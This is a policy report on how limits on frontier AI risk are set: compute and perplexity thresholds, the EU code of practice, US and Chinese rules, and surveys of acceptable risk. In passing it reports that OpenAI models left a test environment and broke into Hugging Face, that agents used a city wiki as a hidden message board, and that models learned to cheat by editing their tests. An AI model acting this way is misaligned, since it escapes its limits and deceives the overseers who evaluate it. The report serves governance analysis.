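In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. Each framework received a percentage score for how fully it met the criteria.

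Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Every company scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance. Most frameworks also did not specify the capability level at which the company would pause development or describe a systematic search for unknown risks. The graders calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. Companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting each other's practices, but they would still fall far short of the standard.

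The percentages grade what companies have written and do not directly measure how dangerous their models are. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions that it never published. SaferAI's researchers also favour their own method of deriving limits from a numerical tolerance, and companies that do this score higher on their criteria. Someone who thinks risk estimates are too unreliable for this would give those criteria less weight. But the demand for precise numbers is not the only reason for the low scores on tolerance, since a company could also earn credit by describing clearly which outcomes it would not accept and how unlikely they would have to be.

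Several of the graded frameworks have since changed. Anthropic rewrote its framework less than three months later. The new version would probably lose marks for removing the general commitment to pause and gain some for regular Risk Reports and outside review. Meta updated its framework in April 2026 and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and OpenAI has added its safety cases. Anthropic could improve its weakest area without new science by publishing the range of probabilities it means by "low". METR's reviewers could then dispute the range, and readers of the next Risk Report could tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" meant the risk had doubled or had grown twentyfold.

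## Limits based on training compute and text prediction

A rating such as "low" is hard for outsiders to check. Developers can calculate training compute and perplexity exactly, and both have become candidates for setting limits. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it already appears in law. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using it to set limits that all leading developers would share.

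### Counting operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it, so the usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose that a model has 500 billion parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If 10,000 chips each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second, the job lasts almost six months. (The model and the chips are invented.)

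The estimate covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks such as solving a problem or writing a working program. The compute total under California's law includes these later stages, and the EU's total also includes operations used to generate artificial training data.

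### A first filter

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. The invented model would therefore be above the European threshold but below the American ones.

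A compute threshold saves regulators from examining thousands of small models. It makes sense to set the threshold low and use better tests on the models above it, because including a harmless model only gives its developer some extra work, while people outside the company might never examine a dangerous model that falls below it. Koessler and colleagues recommended compute thresholds only for deciding which models to examine further.

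The filter works as long as the most capable models also take the most operations to train. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that lawmakers were relying on this assumption just as companies turned to other ways of improving models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. The operations a model uses to answer questions do not count as training. Even within training, some stages add more ability per operation than others, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains, so two models with the same total can differ a lot in ability.

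On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that many took "considerably less" and that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. The thresholds in American laws may therefore still cover the very best models while missing others close behind them. These laws would not apply to a company whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

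Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a rule based only on a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the statement, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. The recommendation is more credible because Anthropic would be giving up an advantage.

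A lower threshold would also go out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. A tenfold cut in the threshold therefore makes up for about two years of progress, or less if AI is speeding up the research. The lower threshold would also cover more models that are no longer remarkable.

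The disclosure also matters for international agreements. backslashN worries that many proposals depend on monitoring the largest groups of chips because they assume nobody can build a dangerous model without them. The 10,000 chips in the example could complete 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, so inspectors might have to find much smaller sites.

### What perplexity measures

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate perplexity, researchers give it a real text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually followed. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

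perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave three successive words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A model that predicted every word correctly with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

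Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is about 1.39 in the example. OpenAI has published its models' scores, some of which appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns below convert these scores, assuming, as is usual, natural logarithms and one score per token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
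|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

Two developers can compare text-prediction scores only if they test their models on the same text. A standard contract is much easier to predict than a poem, so a mediocre model tested on contracts could score better than an excellent one tested on poems. The text must also be new to both models, because a model can memorise passages from its training data.

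Limits based on text prediction also need a common unit, because perplexity per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose one model treats "unbelievable" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both give the whole word the same probability, since 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the first has a perplexity of 16 per token and the second a perplexity of 4. Averaging over words or characters instead of tokens removes the difference.

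Measuring a limit per token could decide which company it restrains. Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Anthropic's models would therefore appear much closer to the limit than they really were.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a system to predict a very large body of text. A model has to pick up some mathematics to predict the next line of a proof, for example. Better prediction can therefore bring abilities that nobody planned, and a capability test covers only the abilities somebody thought to test. Developers can also measure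 perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before staff or customers use the model.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit and stay within it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Many developers now monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects this method to become less reliable as perplexity falls, and suggests that developing a successor to it could be the milestone for moving past the first limit.

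Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, gave the idea a broader purpose on 30 November, when they called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They want the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. However, Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

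### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's scores and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first problem is that a limit on loss misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models on a scale that combines many abilities. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 to GPT-4o's 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

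OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's score, the limit would hardly have affected most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Kaplan's figures are a good reason not to use perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and had already listed advances outside pretraining among the problems with the idea.

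Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives some real words a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but a subtler change might be enough because the differences that matter are small. If a developer made its model 20 times less confident about the correct token in 2% of cases, log-perplexity would rise by 0.06, for example from 0.70 to 0.76.

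Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think competent auditors could catch the worst cases by reading the training code and data, and by training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Deciding what counts as cheating would be harder if a company changed its training method for a legitimate reason and the model's score got worse as a result.

Finally, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments (simulated tasks with rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. For example, a model can learn to cheat if its reward depends on passing a test that it can edit.

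Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares downloadable models with equally good pretraining. Their abilities still improved about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because the companies in the data had no limit to work around.

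*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also keep looking for better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. They could then use all of these methods at once when the limit loosened, and a thief or a company that broke the agreement could use them sooner. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party oversees it, because a delay gives people time to prepare and it is easier to improve an imperfect standard than to start without one. Their position seems right for a temporary limit with auditors, but without auditors the companies most willing to manipulate their scores would gain the most.

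### How much harm would the limits allow?

The bank calculated its limit of one error in 2,000 conversations from its board's decision about ten customers a month. Nobody can make a similar calculation for 10²⁶ operations or a log-perplexity of 0.70, because neither figure includes a probability or severity of harm, and no risk model connects either one to an attack on a hospital. As Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of OpenAI's graph, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

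This is not a serious fault in a compute threshold, because crossing it only leads to a closer examination, and regulators can then judge the risk with better evidence. OpenAI wants a perplexity limit to be binding, so that crossing it too early would break an agreement. The tolerance for harm would then depend on what developers had to demonstrate before crossing the limit.

Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is closest to Pachocki's milestone, and an example with invented figures shows how much that milestone matters. Suppose a company's model does a million tasks a month and attempts serious sabotage in 1 of every 100,000, or ten times a month. If "adequate" monitoring means stopping 90% of attempts, one succeeds every month. If it means stopping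 99.9%, one succeeds about every eight years, though the perplexity limit could be the same in both cases.

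## The EU code of practice and other government rules

A developer whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold normally has a legal duty to assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The EU AI Act does not specify how much of this risk a developer may accept. A code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a procedure for deciding. The developer states in advance how much risk it will accept, shows that its model stays within that limit, and sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

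### Who signed, and what signing means

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act is binding. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign can show they obey the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they used other methods. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the work on safety and security, add in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore still find that a company that followed every step had accepted too much risk.

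The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but they must still obey the Act if they offer models in the EU, and outsiders can still judge them by the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) uses the code's rule on acceptable risk to assess eight developers, including these three.

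The safety chapter applies to only a few of the signatories. The experts who chaired the drafting expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### How a company sets its tiers

A signatory begins by listing the systemic risks its model could pose. The list must include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, builds a risk model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It may give the estimate as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but the chapter also allows a word such as "moderate" or "critical", so Anthropic's "low" would probably be acceptable.

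Next, the company defines "systemic risk tiers", which are mostly capability thresholds. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must refer to what the model can do. They may also include estimates of risk or the model's tendencies, such as how often it deceives its users. For other risks, the company can choose a different kind of acceptance criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

The tiers must also be measurable, which in practice means that two competent testers should be able to agree on whether a model has reached one. "Highly skilled at hacking" fails that standard. "Completes half of these 400 attack tasks without human help" comes much closer, but the company still has to specify the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a 30% chance of completing a task on each attempt has an 83% chance of completing it at least once in five. A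 company could therefore keep the same tier but make it much harder to reach by allowing only one attempt.

At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities, and the company must estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. It also describes the safeguards each tier requires. These requirements give the AI Office some warning. A company need not stop when it reaches a tier, provided it has the safeguards ready and has defined a higher tier.

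Finally, the company must justify why its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Here it should state its tolerance, but the chapter does not require a number. Without one, the overall risk is difficult to judge, because capability tiers can't be combined the way probabilities can. For example, a company that accepted a 1% yearly chance of disaster from each of the four compulsory risks would accept a total of about 3.9%, if the risks are independent.

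### The safety margin

A signatory can't simply compare its test result with the tier. It has to leave a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may not have brought out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been wrong in the past.
- People may get around the safeguards or switch them off, or the model may subvert them.

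The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters is an example of the last kind. The chapter requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't set its size. A single figure for every company would be hard to defend, since Anthropic could not justify even the fixed margin it had set for itself. But the word "appropriate" leaves the size largely up to the company.

### A model just below a cyber tier

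Suppose that a developer's second cyber tier begins when a model can complete 50% of a large class of realistic attack tasks without help. Below the tier, the developer considers ordinary filters sufficient. A model that reaches it needs identity checks on customers and constant monitoring as well. A new model completes 160 of 400 sample tasks, or 40%, so it appears to be 10 points below the tier. (The developer and all its figures are invented.)

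Chance affects the result because the 400 tasks are only a sample. If the tasks are independent, the 95% upper bound on the model's true score is about 44%. The developer also knows from earlier models that outside users find better prompts and tools within weeks of release, which typically adds 5 points to the score. It plans to reassess the model in six months and expects its own updates to add half a point a month until then.

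| Allowance | Score after adding it | Distance below the tier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10 points |
| Chance in the choice of tasks | 44% | 6 points |
| Better prompts and tools | 49% | 1 point |
| Six months of updates | 52% | 2 points above it |

The required margin was 12 points, but the model's was 10. The developer should therefore treat the model as having reached the tier, even though no test score has exceeded 40%.

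However, a less cautious developer could reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If it used its best estimate of the score and made no allowance for chance, it would expect the model to reach 48% after six months, still under the tier. There would be roughly a one in five chance that the true figure was 50% or more, even if the other two allowances were exactly right. Both developers could describe their margin as appropriate, but they differ in how large a chance of being wrong they accept, which is part of a risk tolerance.

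A bigger test would not help much. Using 1,600 tasks would reduce the allowance for chance from 4 points to 2 and the final score to about 50%, right at the tier, but it would not reduce the other allowances. Reassessing the model every month would help slightly more, reducing the allowance for updates to half a point and the final score to 49.5%. That is a legitimate way to pass, provided the developer does reassess the model every month and can withdraw an update that adds too much to the score.

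### When the risk is unacceptable

Signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or a signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must act before going ahead. It may have to hold back the model, restrict who can use it, or withdraw or recall it if it is already on sale. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the whole assessment.

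In the example, the developer could install the identity checks and monitoring, and test whether they work against skilled attackers. It could also release the model only to security companies it has vetted. If neither made the risk acceptable, it would have to delay the release.

This is a stronger promise than most developers make in their own frameworks, because it covers development as well as release. It also applies to Anthropic, which signed the code and then, in February 2026, withdrew its own general commitment to pause. Anthropic can hold both positions largely because it decides what "acceptable" means.

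Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, how large a margin it left, and what conditions would invalidate its reasoning. The conditions are particularly useful because the AI Office, or anyone else with access to the model, could look for evidence that they have been met. The developer in the example might write that its conclusion fails if outside users raise the score by more than 5 points.

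A company must also give independent evaluators free access to its model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the company can show that the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. It can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These rules make it harder for a company to rely on a generous assessment of its own model.

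### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and the risks of manipulation and loss of control. The Commission can demand documents, test models, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

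The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. More than 30 companies received requests, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Most of them had not already been in informal talks with the AI Office, and the Commission has not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request. A company can be fined for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers.

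Several incidents have tested the new regime. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post". In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission had received an incident report but would not disclose when. The timing matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

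On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission can recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely. The Commission would normally first hold a formal dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A limit that a company chose for itself could therefore become enforceable.

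Checking the companies' reasoning takes skilled staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the safety chapter had supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI safety unit. They also wanted the Commission to pay technical experts much more than usual, as the UK AI Security Institute does.

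### Should the company propose the acceptable level?

A company that follows the EU code, unlike a British nuclear operator, sets its own limits and then argues that it meets them. The AI Office reviews those limits.

One argument for this arrangement is that the company knows how its model behaves and how its safeguards work, and can test the model during training. The AI Office sees much of this later and in summary. Another is that estimates of AI risk are so uncertain that an official number might be badly wrong, and every company would then rely on it.

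Company limits are also easier to change than numbers written into law, which can go out of date. The AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years, though they wrote their chapter for a handful of companies. A cyber tier written into the Act might have gone out of date even faster, given how quickly models solved AISI's hardest cyber range.

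The code also makes companies commit to their risk tiers before they decide whether to release a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* both see this as a strength. AI Frontiers adds that companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, which outsiders can criticise.

A company may update its framework, which weakens the commitment. If a model scored 52%, the company could raise the tier's threshold to 60%. It would have to record how and why it did so, and send the new framework to the AI Office within five business days. Explaining the change would be embarrassing if the company's only reason was to meet a launch date. But benchmarks go out of date, so the company would often have a legitimate reason too.

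The main objection is that the company has a conflict of interest. The company in the cyber example will lose sales if it waits, and it can avoid waiting, without moving the tier, by deciding that it needn't allow for chance. The AI Office could challenge that decision, but could not point to a published limit on risk that the company had exceeded. The people a cyberattack would harm also have no part in setting the level.

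The limits are also hard to compare. One company's cyber tier might begin when a model completes half of 400 attack tasks, and another's when a model raises novices' success in a trial by 25 percentage points. Both tiers are measurable, but nobody can tell from them which company accepts more harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to work towards a common standard for tiers. They concluded that quantitative tiers clarify the connection between dangerous abilities and expected harm, and that companies should use systematic qualitative methods where quantitative ones don't work.

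The objections are persuasive about who should choose the tolerance, but less so about who should estimate the risk. A company's technical knowledge helps it judge whether a model would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, but gives it no special authority to decide whether the public should accept that increase. The AI Office receives every signatory's framework unredacted, so it is well placed to compare them and publish a reference level for each of the four compulsory risks. Companies could then propose a different level if they justified it. The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and a review would be a good opportunity to try this.

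### What other governments have decided

Governments outside the EU have also largely left developers to decide how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable. These governments differ more in how precisely they define the harm.

| Rules | Who sets the acceptable level of risk? | How does the state define the harm? | What must companies disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The company, with review by the AI Office | By kind | Reports to the AI Office and public summaries |
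| California's SB 53 | The company | By kind and severity | Its framework, reports on new models, and serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company | By kind and severity, much as in California | Its framework and serious incidents |
| White House accord | The company | By kind | A roadmap for safety controls |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody | By kind, with grades of risk | Nothing, because it is guidance |

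### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. Lawmakers set a threshold for severity but not for probability, so one company could treat a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 as material while another ignored anything below 1 in 50.

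Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains their capability thresholds and safeguards, and they must follow it. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. That is a small sum for the largest companies, but the law turns a voluntary policy into a legal obligation. It may also encourage vagueness, because it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards" than a promise to block 99% of attacks. Publication partly counters this, because critics can compare a vague framework with a precise one.

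New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The ban would have set a legal limit on risk, although courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to drop the ban and bring the law close to California's. The final law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office to oversee the companies. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

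### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Two of these companies have not signed the EU code.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: each company sets up controls to monitor its models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the results. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical risks. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact,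 back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

The companies later agreed dates. By 31 December 2026, each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date applies to the auditors' findings.

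The January standards could contain the accord's first measurable limits, but the companies will write them, and they will apply to controls. An auditor might confirm that a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, as designed, without asking whether the remaining 10% is tolerable. A company could answer that question by stating in its standards the most residual risk each control may leave, but the accord does not require it to.

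### China's framework and the Shanghai lines

China's government published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It lists dangers ranging from faulty training data to misuse for weapons and loss of human control, and suggests measures against each. It also proposes five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it operates. The framework does not give a probability for any grade or state which grade would be unacceptable.

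Chinese officials do set numerical pass marks for a different kind of harm. In 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued requirements for public chatbots, including a test in which at least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 or more questions must be free of prohibited content. Anyone can check a result against this limit, but it allows up to 100 prohibited answers in 1,000, and an insult and a recipe for poison count equally as failures.

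The most developed Chinese limits for frontier risks come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. For each kind of danger, their July 2025 framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an intolerable outcome. The researchers apply these lines to seven areas, including cyberattacks, persuasion, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. They consider where people would use the model, who or what could cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible.

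A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and the developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, between the two lines, the developer strengthens safeguards and limits access. Beyond the red line, it suspends development or release. The researchers' first assessment, also in July 2025, placed every model they tested in the green or yellow zone. The lines do not bind any company, and like the EU's tiers they do not include an acceptable probability of disaster.

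The yellow line does have an advantage over the EU code's safety margin, because it is a published point at which a developer has to act. The company with the cyber tier at 50% needed a margin of 12 points, so it could have set a yellow line at 38% before it tested the model. A score of 40% would then have led to tighter controls at once, and the company could not have argued afterwards about how much to allow for chance.

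## Asking experts and the public how much risk is acceptable

Most governments let developers decide how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable, although the public would bear much of that risk. Researchers have two older ways to find out how much risk a society will accept: studying the risks people already take, or asking people what risks they would accept.

### What people do and what they say

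In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using economic data to work out which trade-offs between risk and benefit a society already accepts. Economists call these revealed preferences. On this view, if Britons kept driving when road accidents killed about 1 in 10,000 of them each year, they thought driving was worth the risk. According to *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog summary of later research, Starr also suggested that people demand stricter standards for risks they do not choose.

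People's choices can be a poor guide to which risks they find acceptable, because they may not know how large a risk is or may have no other way to get to work. Choices are an even poorer guide for AI. Someone who asks a chatbot what to cook accepts the chance of a bad recipe, but this doesn't show whether they accept the chance that a criminal will use the same model to attack a hospital.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues measured stated preferences by asking people directly how much risk was acceptable. Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. They generally thought current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that people have accepted the risks around them. But they allowed more risk where they saw more benefit.

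The researchers also found that people's views of a risk were largely explained by how much they dreaded it and how unknown it was. People dreaded risks that were catastrophic or certain to kill. Unknown risks were new, delayed, involuntary or poorly understood by science. An AI disaster would probably rate high on both, so people may want a lower limit on risk from AI than from a familiar danger that kills as many.

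In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in August 2013, and excluded eight who had clearly not read the instructions. Some participants scored the benefits of all 30 items and others scored the risk of death, giving 10 to the lowest item and scoring the rest in proportion. Everyone then decided whether each item was acceptable, could be riskier, or was too risky. Anyone who chose "too risky" stated how many times safer it would have to be.

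| Activity | Benefit score | Risk score | Times safer it must be (people who had scored risks) | Times safer it must be (people who had scored benefits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 60 | 50 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Skiing | 21 | 29 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Handguns | 26 | 77 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Commercial aviation | 51 | 34 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A figure below 1 means that, on average, people would have accepted more risk than there was.

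Anyone who knows the current death rate can turn these answers into a limit. Making driving 7.9 times safer would reduce the 32,719 American road deaths of 2013 to about 4,100 a year, and making it 4.7 times safer would reduce them to about 7,000. Revealed preferences would put the limit near 32,719, because people were still driving. Asking people and observing their behaviour therefore give limits that differ by a factor of five to eight, even for one of the best-understood risks in the country.

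The answers are also unstable. People who had just thought about the dangers of driving wanted more safety than people who had just thought about its benefits. With so few participants, this could be chance, and for some activities the difference was reversed. A regulator who followed the averages literally would make skiing twelve times safer but barely reduce the risk from handguns, which had the highest risk score. An average near 1 can also result when some people want far more safety and others are content with less.

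In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed the ways of finding a "socially acceptable" threshold for risk and doubted that one could be identified.

### What 166 experts thought about thresholds

The largest survey on AI thresholds asked experts how to set a limit, but not what the limit should be. The OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative ran it in September and October 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 invited experts took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and fewer than 130 experts answered those about who should set thresholds.

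| Question | Answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | A panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| | Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | AI companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| | AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| What should justify a risk threshold? | Expert opinion on acceptable risk | 0.63 |
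| | Thresholds from other industries | 0.61 |
| | Costs and benefits | 0.59 |
| | Risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
| Who should contribute? | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| | Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| | The people most affected | 1.04 |
| | The public | 0.66 |

Scores at the extremes are clearer than those near zero, which can mean either indifference or an even split. Of all 98 statements, the experts most firmly rejected the one that companies alone should set thresholds. They agreed even more strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence the process. Both results count against the developers' own frameworks and against EU rules that let a company propose how much risk is acceptable.

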